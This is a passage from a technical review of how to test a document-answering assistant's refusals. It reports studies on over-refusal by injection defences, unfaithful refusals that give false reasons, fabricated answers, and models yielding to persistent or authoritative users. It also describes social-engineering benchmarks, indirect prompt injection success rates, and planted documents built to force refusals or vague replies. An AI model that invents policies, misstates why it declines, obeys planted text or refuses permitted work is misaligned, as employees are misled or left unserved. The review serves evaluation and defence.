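Plausible inventions are particularly hard for models to catch. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests that contained something impossible or nonexistent. When the request named a nonexistent package for npm, a public library of JavaScript code, the models treated it as real on 94% of prompts. They were about seven times more likely to accept a correctly spelled fictional package than a typing error. The choice of request predicted the outcome more than twice as well as the choice of model. A handbook test should therefore include schemes that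 many real companies have, such as a "leave buy-back scheme", because they are much more believable than an outlandish one.

Models sometimes object to false claims, but *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that their objections are often indirect or mixed with agreement. They became more ambiguous when the prompt sounded more authoritative. In a study with crowdworkers, the replies were ineffective at correcting or preventing misconceptions. For example, an employee who reads "Great question! Buy-back schemes vary, so check the details with personnel" will probably conclude that there is a scheme.

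De and Pavuluri tried two related pretexts on their pain transcripts. In one, the prompt stated that intake notes showed significant pain and asked the model to confirm the level. No model gave a confident score in more than 16% of these trials. In the other, the user claimed to have listened to the recording and suggested a score of about 8 out of 10. Llama 3.1 8B then gave a confident score in 99% of trials and GPT-4o mini in 42%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

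These two pretexts give the model more evidence than an order to answer does. A note about a patient's pain is some evidence of pain, and someone who heard the voice had information that the transcript lacks. But the instructions told the models to use only the transcript, and the models could not verify either claim. The same applies when an employee writes, "My colleague sold five days last year." The assistant can attribute the report to the employee, but it shouldn't present it as company policy. In the UNICC audit, both systems rarely corrected false premises, which shows that a model can miss them even when its own documents contain the correction.

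### Persistence

Asking again can be reasonable. If the first search missed a page, an employee who writes "I'm sure it's in chapter four" gives the assistant a useful hint. The assistant should look again and change its reply if it finds the rule. If the second search also finds nothing, a third or tenth request is no reason to change the reply.

Most experiments on pushback don't test whether a model will maintain a refusal, because they begin with an answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) is typical. It tests four kinds of objection to a model's reply, including a claim of expertise and an emotional appeal, but over 80% of its questions are trivia that the model first answered correctly. This measures whether a model abandons a good answer, but the handbook assistant needs to maintain a good refusal. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition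 to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) comes closer. After a model chooses "Unknown" in a multiple-choice question, a second message urges it to overcome its limits and makes it pick one of the other options. Because the message removes the option to abstain, the experiment tests which answer the model picks when forced, not whether it would keep refusing.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found that a user's insistence can increase refusals. They gave four open-weight models questions that each model had already answered wrongly without documents. In one condition, the models received passages likely to be on topic, but with the correct answer filtered out. The user claimed to be certain of the model's earlier wrong answer and asked for confirmation. Compared with the plain question, this raised refusals by 41.3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b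 and 21.1 for Qwen3.5. It made almost no difference to Gemma, and Nemotron hardly ever refused any version of the question.

Part of this increase may come from the request for confirmation, because "I can't confirm that" is easy for a model to write and Pagadala and colleagues counted it as abstention. The user also insisted only once, so the result doesn't show what happens when a user keeps insisting. When the passages did contain the answer, insistence lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4% and raised its refusals from 0.4% to 8.3%.

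An earlier mistake by the assistant reduced refusals more than an insistent user did, at least for Gemma. Pagadala and colleagues added the model's wrong answer to the conversation as if the model had already stated it confidently. When the passages lacked the answer, Gemma's refusals fell by 31.9 points. Of the 383 questions it had declined without this history, it still declined 190 but repeated the wrong answer to 160. If a persistent user gets an assistant to invent a leave policy, that answer stays in the conversation and may make the next refusal less likely.

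### Social engineering in a shop

In TACT-Bench, a simulated customer combines persistence with several other pretexts to get a shop's assistant to break its policy. Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote 17 families of scenarios for the test. In one, the customer wants a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. Depending on the scenario, the customer may plead urgency, claim authority, say that another agent already agreed, or threaten to involve a manager. The assistant has the policy in its instructions, and its tools act on a simulated database.

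For comparison, Hashemi Rad and colleagues ran a plainer version in which the customer had the same goal and facts but no prepared story or tactics. They also built a longer version in which the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task. For example, the customer might name someone to collect an order, then ask to have a gift-card balance sent to a new address. The percentages below are failure rates, so lower is better.

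| Assistant | No prepared tactics | Story and tactics | Legitimate task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |

The prepared tactics raised the failure rate for every assistant, and the legitimate task raised it by another 14 to 24 points. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the second increase to trust built up earlier in the conversation. A longer conversation could also be the cause, because it puts the policy further back in the text. They checked this with two assistants by spreading the ordinary attack over more turns, to about the same length. The average failure rate was 39.9%, compared with 57.2% after a legitimate task. Sending two assistants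 the full policy again just before the attack didn't lower the failure rate (51.3% with the reminder and 50.4% without).

"Trust" may be too human a word for what happens in the model. A simpler possibility is that after a series of completed requests, the likeliest continuation is to complete the next one. Under either explanation, we would expect the handbook assistant to be vulnerable too, although TACT-Bench tests forbidden actions, not missing answers. The shop model breaks a written rule when it yields, while the handbook assistant may find no rule at all and supply an answer of its own. A tester could check whether the effect carries over by having the employee ask three questions that the handbook answers before asking about selling leave.

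## What happens when the pressure comes from the retrieved documents?

An employee who asks plainly whether staff can sell unused leave puts no pressure on the handbook assistant, but the search results may. The possibilities run from harmless to hostile:

- The search finds nothing useful, only the fire drill and the dress code. The model has to notice that no passage is relevant.
- The search finds a near-miss passage, the paragraph on paying departing staff. The model has to notice that a relevant passage doesn't cover this employee.
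- The search finds a misleading passage, which wrongly states that all staff can sell five days a year. This passage is relevant and answers the question, so the model would need some reason to doubt it.
- The search finds a planted instruction, which orders the assistant to do something. It contains no evidence, and it changes the reply only if the model obeys text that it should merely read.

Only the last of these requires an attacker. A misleading passage may be deliberately false, but it may also be an outdated rule, such as one from 2019 that nobody deleted.

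### Unrelated and near-miss passages

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, compared the first two cases directly. They took 100 expert-written questions about the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, a reference work on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question, they removed the passage that supports the answer, along with the rest of its topic in the book. They then gave four open-weight models ten other passages, chosen at random or by one of four search methods, and asked for an answer based only on those passages. Each row below covers 400 replies.

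| How the ten passages were chosen | Refused |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% |
| GloVe, an older embedding method | 90.0% |
| Contriever, an embedding method | 76.8% |
| BM25, the keyword method | 74.0% |
| Nomic, an embedding method | 73.8% |

The models answered one question in 20 when given random passages and about one in four when given passages from the better search methods. Franzone and colleagues explain that GloVe returned obviously unrelated passages, while BM25, Contriever and Nomic returned passages on the right topic. If that is correct, a company that installs a better search engine could lower its assistant's refusal rate on unanswerable questions without changing the language model.

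Some of those answers may have been legitimate. After one topic is removed from a law book, another chapter may still bear on the question, and a good search method would find it.

Irrelevant passages also caused refusals when the supporting passage was present. Models attempted an answer 81.2% of the time when given only the supporting passage, and 70.2% of the time with nine GloVe passages added. The GloVe passages, which models easily rejected on their own, did the most damage alongside real evidence. Franzone and colleagues' figures suggest that most of the damage came from fewer attempts, though they attribute most of it to poorer answers. Attempts fell by 11 points, and answers that were correct, complete and fully supported fell by 12.7.

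### Searching again

Some assistants can run several searches before they reply, so a model that finds nothing useful can keep searching. *HopRefusalBench* measures how this affects refusal, using 889 questions that each link several facts and contain one fault. For a company handbook, such a question might be "What is the phone number of the person who runs the sabbatical scheme?" A model that searches for the phone number may not detect that the company has no such scheme.

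Its main measure is the target-aware correct halting rate:

$$\text{TCHR} = \frac{\text{questions declined for the intended reason}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Asking for clarification also counts as declining, and so does a qualified reply that avoids answering as if the fault weren't there. For the sabbatical question, the assistant would have to state that there is no scheme, not just that it couldn't find the number.

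Ten models answered every question twice, once without search and once with up to eight searches of Wikipedia. The prompts did not mention that refusing was allowed. With search, the rate fell for nine of the ten models. The table shows six of them, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Without search | With search | Runs with no final reply | With search, finished runs only |
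|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 47.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 54.8% | 35.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.5% | 18.7% | 40.4% | 31.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 23.3% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 0.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 4.6% | 45.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 31.6% to 17.0% because more of its runs used up all eight searches and ended with no reply, not because it made up more answers. The share of questions it answered in spite of the fault also fell, from 64.2% to 35.1%, and the same share fell in eight of the ten models. Among finished runs, five of the ten models did better with search than without it. This comparison probably makes search look better than it is, because the unfinished runs are likely to contain the harder questions. A deployed assistant would also have to send the user something after the eighth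 search, and nobody knows whether these models would have declined or invented an answer.

The evidence of harm is cleaner for GPT-5.4 because it almost always finished. Search overturned 36.4% of its correct refusals and turned only 9.9% of its other replies into correct refusals. Some replies would have changed in any second run, but chance alone doesn't obviously explain why the total number of correct refusals fell.

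When a retrieved page exposed the fault, models still kept searching and then answered in 15.8% to 42.4% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 declined for the right reason most often when the fault was in the last step (38.5% of questions), less often when it was in the first (16.7%) and least often when it was in the middle (7.8%).

The order of difficulty by cause, with false premises easiest, then unknown answers, then underspecified questions, also makes sense for a model that searches. A page can contradict a false premise, but few pages state that an answer is unknown, and no page can supply a detail the user left out.

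*HopRefusalBench* took these three causes from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026). They had found a milder effect on simpler questions, testing nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%, a drop of seven percentage points (the 12.8% drop given in the paper is relative). Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates of the other eight fell by about two and a half points on average, though Kimi-K2's rose slightly.

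Long chains of reasoning and the limit of eight searches therefore account for much of the larger drops in *HopRefusalBench*. Xie and colleagues also counted any suitable abstention, whatever reason the model gave. Underspecified questions were the hardest in both studies. With search, the nine models abstained on only 22.0% of them.

Xie and colleagues then sorted the retrieved documents by whether they seemed to support an answer or indicated that the question had none. Six models abstained on 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when every document seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when every document indicated that there was none. The two groups contain different questions, though, so the documents may not explain the whole difference. A famous unsolved problem, for example, may be easy to decline whatever the search returns.

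Documents of the helpful kind made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches found, because people mostly write down what they know. Handbooks have the same bias. They describe the schemes a company offers and rarely list the ones it doesn't, so an assistant usually has to infer from silence that a scheme doesn't exist. (A search tool that reports finding nothing at least makes the silence visible.)

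### Misleading passages

To separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the question, Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, asked the same questions with four different sets of five passages:

- Supportive: only passages that contain the answer, repeated where necessary to make five.
- Degraded: three of these and two near misses.
- Missing: five near misses, which the search ranked highly but which lack the answer.
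- Misleading: four near misses and one genuine passage in which the answer has been changed.

In his example, someone asks who sang a particular song. The genuine passage names Tami Lynn, and the altered one is identical except that it names Anne Archer.

He tested three open-weight models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and did not train them further. The questions came from two sets based on Wikipedia, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. When the prompt told the models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, they refused as follows:

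| Passages | Correct behaviour | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Answer | 20.7% |
| Degraded | Answer | 21.0% |
| Missing | Refuse | At least 99% |
| Misleading | Refuse | 58.4% |

The first two rows are almost the same, probably because the degraded set still contains the answer three times. The 58.4% is an average. Given misleading passages, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 25.7% of the time on Natural Questions but 72.1% of the time on HotpotQA, where a question combines facts from more than one passage. Setiawan suggests that changing one fact in a chain often makes it contradict the others, which the model can detect.

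Across all the models, 63% of the answers to misleading passages repeated the planted name and 3% gave the correct one.

The models' near-perfect record with missing passages is surprising next to the legal results, since both tests used near-miss passages. Two differences may explain it. Setiawan made every model first fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain", so declining was an explicit choice. His questions also ask for a single name or date, and it is easy to see when a passage doesn't contain one. In the legal test, a general rule from another chapter can seem to answer a question about whether a judge must excuse a juror. The question about selling leave is closer to the legal kind, so a handbook tester should expect the lower refusal rates seen in the legal results.

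It's debatable whether a model that repeats a planted name has done anything wrong. The prompt limited it to the passages, and one of them contained an answer. The reply isn't a fabrication by the definition used here, because the available evidence supports it. Setiawan counts it as a failure anyway, along with the few replies that gave the correct name from memory, because he is testing whether models detect unreliable passages. He also accepts that the instruction to abstain covers only insufficient passages, not incorrect ones.

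An employee who is told that staff can sell five days a year has received a false rule, so the system has failed. Blaming the model seems harsh unless something else in the prompt gave it grounds for doubt, such as an old date or a second page that disagrees. A tester should at least count repeated false statements separately from inventions, because fixing the first requires a cleaner corpus and fixing the second requires a better model. Both occurred in Setiawan's tests, where 36.2% of the answers to misleading passages, over all the prompts and checks, were neither the planted name nor the correct one.

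He tested three ways to make the models refuse more often when the passages were misleading. Asking them to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient raised refusals from 58.4% to 62.2%, but also raised over-refusal. The other two methods compared the passages with the model's answer from memory. In the simpler one, the model answers once with the passages and once without, and the system abstains if the answer without passages is confident and differs from the other. This raised refusals on misleading passages to 86.7%, but it also raised refusals on supportive ones from 20.7% to 66.6%. In the third method, a separate model checks whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. Its refusal rates were 86.0% on misleading passages and 45.3% on supportive ones.

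Neither comparison would help the handbook assistant much, because the model has no memory of this company's rules. Phi-4-mini had a similar problem on HotpotQA. Without passages, it declined 95% of the questions, so the simpler comparison had very few answers to use and raised refusals on misleading passages only from 86.4% to 87.0%.

Setiawan tested three small models and none of the largest ones. In a sample he checked, about 13% of the altered passages were clumsy enough to be recognizable, so more careful alterations might be more effective than these figures suggest.

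Accurate documents can counteract false ones. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, gave models health questions along with helpful, harmful or deliberately deceptive documents. Deceptive documents made the models' answers agree much less often with the medically correct ones, but the models remained robust when the search had also returned helpful documents. Unanswerable questions lack this protection, so the questions an assistant should decline are also the ones on which a false page can most easily mislead it. For example, the handbook has no rule on selling leave, so nothing in it contradicts a planted page on the subject.

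### Planted instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides text in a web page, email or document, hoping a model will follow it as an instruction. Models are vulnerable to this, as they are to typed overrides, because they identify the speaker partly by how the text sounds. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the security company Gray Swan, warns in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

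Developers and testers increasingly report how often such attacks succeed within a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives early figures from a Gray Swan test. VentureBeat reports figures for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, from its system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and for other companies' models. The newest figures come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in late 2026.

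| Model and setting | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not given | 2.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 2.3% within 15 |
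| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Not given | 94.3% within 15 |

These rows come from several tests, so small differences between them mean little. The two rows for Claude Opus 4.6 are the most instructive because the same model was never breached in one setting and usually breached in the other (78.6%). Additional safeguards lowered that figure only to 57.1%.

An attack success rate for a single attempt can look reassuring, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rises from 3.1% on one attempt to 20.0% within 15 attempts. Few companies publish more than one figure. In a mid-2026 comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic gave success rates for different numbers of attempts. Gray Swan's tracker covers more developers, and iAfrica reports that Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations. Rates vary widely between models. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, published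 by Fakti.bg, reports that attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, close to 30 times the rate for Gemini 4 Argon.

These tests focus on whether an attacker can control a model's actions, not on whether the model makes things up. In describing its browser tests, Anthropic lists actions an attacker might exploit, such as opening web addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files. An assistant that can only search a handbook can't do any of these, so a planted instruction can only change its reply, for instance by telling it to stop admitting that a rule is missing. None of the published rates counts such changes, so a 2% attack success rate doesn't mean a 98% refusal rate on unanswerable questions.

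A model could do very well on these tests and still accept every misleading passage. Training a model to ignore commands in documents doesn't teach it how to handle a page that states a false rule but contains no command. Testers should therefore put false statements and instructions in separate documents, because if one page contains both, they can't tell which one misled the model.

The tester should also record whether the search returned the planted page. Suppose the assistant refuses 90 of 100 questions after the tester plants a page, but the search found the page for only 20 of them. If all 10 failures were among those 20, the refusal rate was 50% when the model saw the page. The 90% rate describes the whole system as tested, and a small change to the search engine could lower it sharply.

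A long run of failed attacks is only partly reassuring. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 injection attempts failed, and points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach could still succeed. If the 6,000 were a random sample of future attacks, one could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 2,000 future attacks would succeed, but attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

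### Documents planted to force refusals

An attacker may also want the assistant to refuse. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study "blocking attacks", in which someone plants a document so that the assistant declines a harmless question it could have answered. The attack succeeds only if the search returns the document and the model refuses. It is most practical where outsiders can add to the corpus, as on a wiki or a forum, but an employee with permission to edit the handbook could do it too.

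The older methods used planted instructions or strings of odd text tuned against a particular model. Newer models resist these methods better. On one set of questions, an instruction-based method blocked 74.8% of answers from Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, but only 5.6% from GPT-5.2. A filter for injected instructions cut these figures to 12.2% and 0%.

Li and colleagues therefore developed a method that uses documents with no instructions in them. The documents associate the subject of the question with an apparent legal, social or physical risk, so the model declines on safety grounds. Because developers train their models to avoid much the same risks, a document that works on one model often works on another. After the filter, the method's success rate, averaged over nine models and three sets of questions, was 67.3% higher in relative terms than that of the best earlier method in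 each setting.

For the handbook assistant, such a document could make the rule on carrying over leave look confidential. The corpus still contains the evidence for an answer, but the model now has what looks like a different reason to refuse. A tester who records the stated reason for each refusal would probably notice this, since a routine question about leave shouldn't produce a warning about legal risk.

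*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes planted documents that lead to "soft failures", replies that are fluent and coherent but contain no useful information. For example, an employee who asks how many leave days carry over might be told only that leave policies depend on many factors. These attacks are harder to count because a judge that checks only for refusals or false statements would miss such replies.

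Defences can have the same effect as a blocking attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that agents trained to resist injection can learn to quit whenever their data look suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any document it flags, including the parts the agent needs. Under one attack, an agent protected by PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. PromptGuard still blocked slightly more injections than the rival defence tested, so it would have ranked first if only blocked attacks were counted.

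A test that uses only unanswerable questions has the same weakness, because a planted document that makes the assistant refuse everything would look like an improvement. The tester also has to ask answerable questions with the same documents planted and the same filters running, then compare the over-refusal rate with the rate on a clean corpus. Measuring over-refusal only on the clean corpus would miss both the blocking attack and the overcautious filter.

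## How can a fabricated answer be told from a refusal?

To calculate a refusal rate, a judge, either a person or a model, has to label every reply. The judge often has only two labels, "refused" and "answered". Suppose employees ask the handbook assistant whether they can sell unused leave, and it gives these five replies.

| Reply | Difficulty | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| "The handbook doesn't cover this. You'd get your normal daily rate." | It declines, then answers | Not refused |
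| "You can probably sell about five days, but I'm not certain." | It guesses, with a hedge | Not refused |
| (Blank) | There is nothing to read | Neither; record it separately |
| "Company rules forbid me to discuss leave payments." | It declines, but no such rule exists | Refused, for a false reason |
| "Yes, at your normal daily rate (see *Leaving the company*)." | The page is real but covers only departing staff | Not refused |

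The UNICC assistant declined and then invented a sitcom character's name. To catch such replies, a judge should label each one by what it delivers and ignore what it announces. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, use this rule for harmful requests, because models often announce a refusal and then provide the content, or do the reverse. They label the stated reason separately. After three rounds of practice and revising the instructions, two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed on every action and every reason, so people can apply these labels consistently.

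Hedged replies can be common enough to distort a comparison between models. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested models on biology prompts using a benchmark called *RefusalBench*, which is separate from Muhamed and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. On the riskiest prompts, nine of 18 models tended to give hedged but partly helpful replies, which a yes-or-no label cannot record.

A blank reply may be caused by the model, the provider's filter or the tester's settings. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public refusal benchmarks to six models. With Claude Opus 5, the provider's filter stopped 794 prompts before or during the reply, while the model declined 790 in writing. Jordan also found that GPT-5 mini returned no visible text when its output limit was too low, because its hidden reasoning used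 up the allowance. Testers should therefore save each reply's status codes, since blank text alone doesn't show the cause.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels that separate most of these cases. The paper studies assistants that call a tool for a live fact and get back nothing usable. For example, an employee might ask how many days of leave they have left, and the leave system returns "[REDACTED]" instead of a number.

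| Label | Does it give a value? | What else defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report (H) | No | The stated reason is true | "The leave system returned an unreadable value." |
| Unfaithful refusal (U) | No | The stated reason is false | "I'm not able to look up leave balances." |
| Hedged (X) | Yes | It warns that the value may be wrong | "It looks like 12 days, but that may be out of date." |
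| Fabrication (F) | Yes | It gives no warning | "You have 12 days left." |

The second example is false because the assistant does have a tool for looking up leave balances. Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model passes on a garbled value as if it were the answer.

They calculate two rates from $N$ trials in which the tool failed:

$$\text{fabrication rate} = \frac{N_F}{N} \qquad \text{dishonest rate} = \frac{N_F + N_U}{N}$$

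An unfaithful refusal still withholds the value, so the refusal rate would be $(N_H + N_U)/N$. A company may want to measure both refusal and faithfulness, because an assistant could refuse every time and still mislead employees about why.

The benchmark has 1,024 questions, spread evenly over 16 fictional internal systems and eight kinds of tool failure. The researchers forced the model to call the tool, and every retry returned the same unusable result. They made up all the names and values, so the model couldn't know the answer from training. For the main analysis, they dropped 336 questions about things the tool had never claimed to provide, which left 688. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them.

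With a neutral prompt, the fabrication rate was 8.43% and the dishonest rate 10.17%. Adding an instruction to base the answer on the value returned by the tool raised these to 13.95% and 14.10%. The dishonest rate varied much more by type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
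| Outdated or unavailable data | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A result cut off too early | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| A server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A time-out | 1.2% | 0.0% |

In the last two rows, the tool returned an error, and the model almost always reported it. In the other six, the tool indicated success but returned no usable value. The dishonest rate in the worst of these six conditions is more than three times the 14.10% average. A tester who simulated only server errors and time-outs would conclude that the model never makes up a value under the second prompt.

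Sethi and colleagues give full rates only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the instruction raised the fabrication rate by 5.52 percentage points. For three other models, they report just the increase, which was 17.49 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.33 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.24 for gpt-oss-120b. They add that the smaller models had higher rates to begin with.

Two of the four labels were rare. The gap between the two rates implies about 12 unfaithful refusals among the 688 replies with the neutral prompt, and only one with the instruction. The judge labelled one reply in 5,111 as hedged. The models De and Pavuluri tested expressed low confidence much more often when rating pain, but the prompt asked them for a confidence value. Models may hedge mainly when the response format has a place for it.

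A judge can't tell whether a stated reason is true without knowing what the assistant can do. On the 336 dropped questions, "my tool doesn't provide that" was a true reason, but a judge without the tool's description tends to label it unfaithful. A human annotator checked ten such labels and rejected all ten. A judge for the handbook assistant would need a list of its tools and the company's confidentiality rules.

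The main labels rely on a small check in which one annotator labelled 30 replies. The judge found all ten fabrications in that sample, but a judge that recognised only three-quarters of fabrications would still find all ten about 6% of the time.

### Phrase matching

The easiest way to label replies is to search them for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", then count any reply that contains one as a refusal and the rest as answers. According to *CompOrca* (2026), most work uses a list of thirteen phrases that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, often without changing it. They wrote the list to score attempts to extract harmful content, and later research found it unreliable even for that.

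Jordan compared this method with two model judges from companies other than the tested model's developer. A reply counted as a refusal only if both judges labelled it one.

| Model | Refusals by phrase matching | Refusals by both judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

Phrase matching overcounts refusals by GPT-5 mini, which often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, and undercounts those by Claude Opus 5, which tends to decline in conversational wording that isn't on the phrase list. Phrase matching makes GPT-5 mini look almost five times as likely to refuse as Claude Opus 5, but by the judges' count it is less than twice as likely. No single adjustment would correct both models' figures, because one is too high and the other is too low.

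In other comparisons, trained or general-purpose models also matched human labels better than phrase matching did, by varying margins. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of replies, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, on 96.3%. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a longer list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models, and phrase matching labelled only 77.5% correctly. It missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones, and wrongly labelled only about four answers as refusals. Phrase matching would therefore have given a refusal rate of 28.5%, whereas human annotators found 47%.

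These lists of refusal phrases work especially poorly for document assistants. "The handbook has no rule on selling leave" is a good refusal, but it contains neither an apology nor "I cannot". The tester could add "the handbook has no" to the list, but the program would then also count a reply as a refusal if it began this way and went on to invent a rate.

### Model judges

A model judge receives the question, the reply and a set of definitions, and returns a label. If the assistant answers from documents, the judge also needs the retrieved passages to distinguish a supported correction from an invented one.

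Definitions that work in one test may be wrong for another. Jordan's instructions count a reply as compliance if the user asked for information and correctly learned that the premise was false. That makes sense in a study of whether models cooperate. But if someone testing an employee-handbook assistant used those instructions, the judge would mark the assistant down for correctly telling an employee that the company has no sabbatical scheme.

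With suitable instructions, recent judge models agree with human labels fairly often. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, GPT-4o was right on 94.0% of the 200 replies. The GPT-5.5 judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* matched the human labels on 95% of actions and 93.5% of reasons for declining.

Agreement was lower in a test with retrieved documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open-weight models 346 harmful questions in four settings: without documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the right topic that lacked the answer, and with random documents. They wanted to separate models that were unwilling to answer from models that couldn't find the answer. A Claude model sorted the refusals by reason, and two people checked 100 of its labels.

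| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First person and the judge | 84% | 0.71 |
| Second person and the judge | 85% | 0.73 |
| The two people | 92% | 0.86 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from how often each annotator uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 45%.

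In nearly all the disputed cases, the human raters thought the reply wasn't a refusal. Typically the model apologised for not having the right documents, offered some general insights, and then gave an informative answer, but the judge recorded a refusal for lack of information. Agreement about the reasons for refusal was therefore low largely because the judge missed that the model had answered.

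Other checks also found a bias toward labelling replies as refusals. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three annotators reviewed 500 replies that a small model had labelled as refusals, and by majority vote they rejected about 27% of the labels. Jordan hand-labelled 100 replies, chosen to include many hard ones. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, but differed from Jordan on eight of the 89. In seven of those eight, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and Jordan labelled it compliance. His counts imply that the judges matched his labels on 59 of 60 refusals but only 22 of 29 other replies.

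A second judge can help, depending on how the tester settles disagreements. Weidener and colleagues used three judges and, when all three disagreed, took the most restrictive label. Someone measuring worst-case refusal should instead count a refusal only when the judges agree on it. This rule will reject some real refusals, but it is less likely to hide a weak condition.

### Checking each claim

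Phrase matching and most refusal judges can't detect the fifth reply in the first table, which answers confidently and cites a real page. A claim checker compares the content of a reply with the evidence. For that reply, it would work roughly like this:

1. Split the reply into separate claims, such as "the company pays for unused leave" and "it pays the normal daily rate".
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, and include any condition in the question. The first becomes "the company pays employees who are staying for their unused leave".
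3. Compare each claim with the retrieved passages and decide whether any of them supports it.
4. If the reply cites a page, check whether that particular page supports the claim.
5. Flag the reply if a claim that answers the question has no support.

The second step matters most here. The page on leaving the company mentions payment for unused leave at the normal rate, so it seems to support both original claims, but it doesn't support the rewritten one. The fourth step catches a different error, where the handbook contains the answer but the assistant sends the employee to the wrong page.

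Claim checkers still make many mistakes. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people labelled whether documents support a model's claims. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | Average | Retrieval-grounded answers (RAGTruth) | Expert questions (ExpertQA) |
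|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 85.9% | 60.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | 84.0% | 59.2% |

A checker that correctly passes 85% of supported claims can still raise false alarms in many replies. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one claim in 56% of replies that contain five supported claims.

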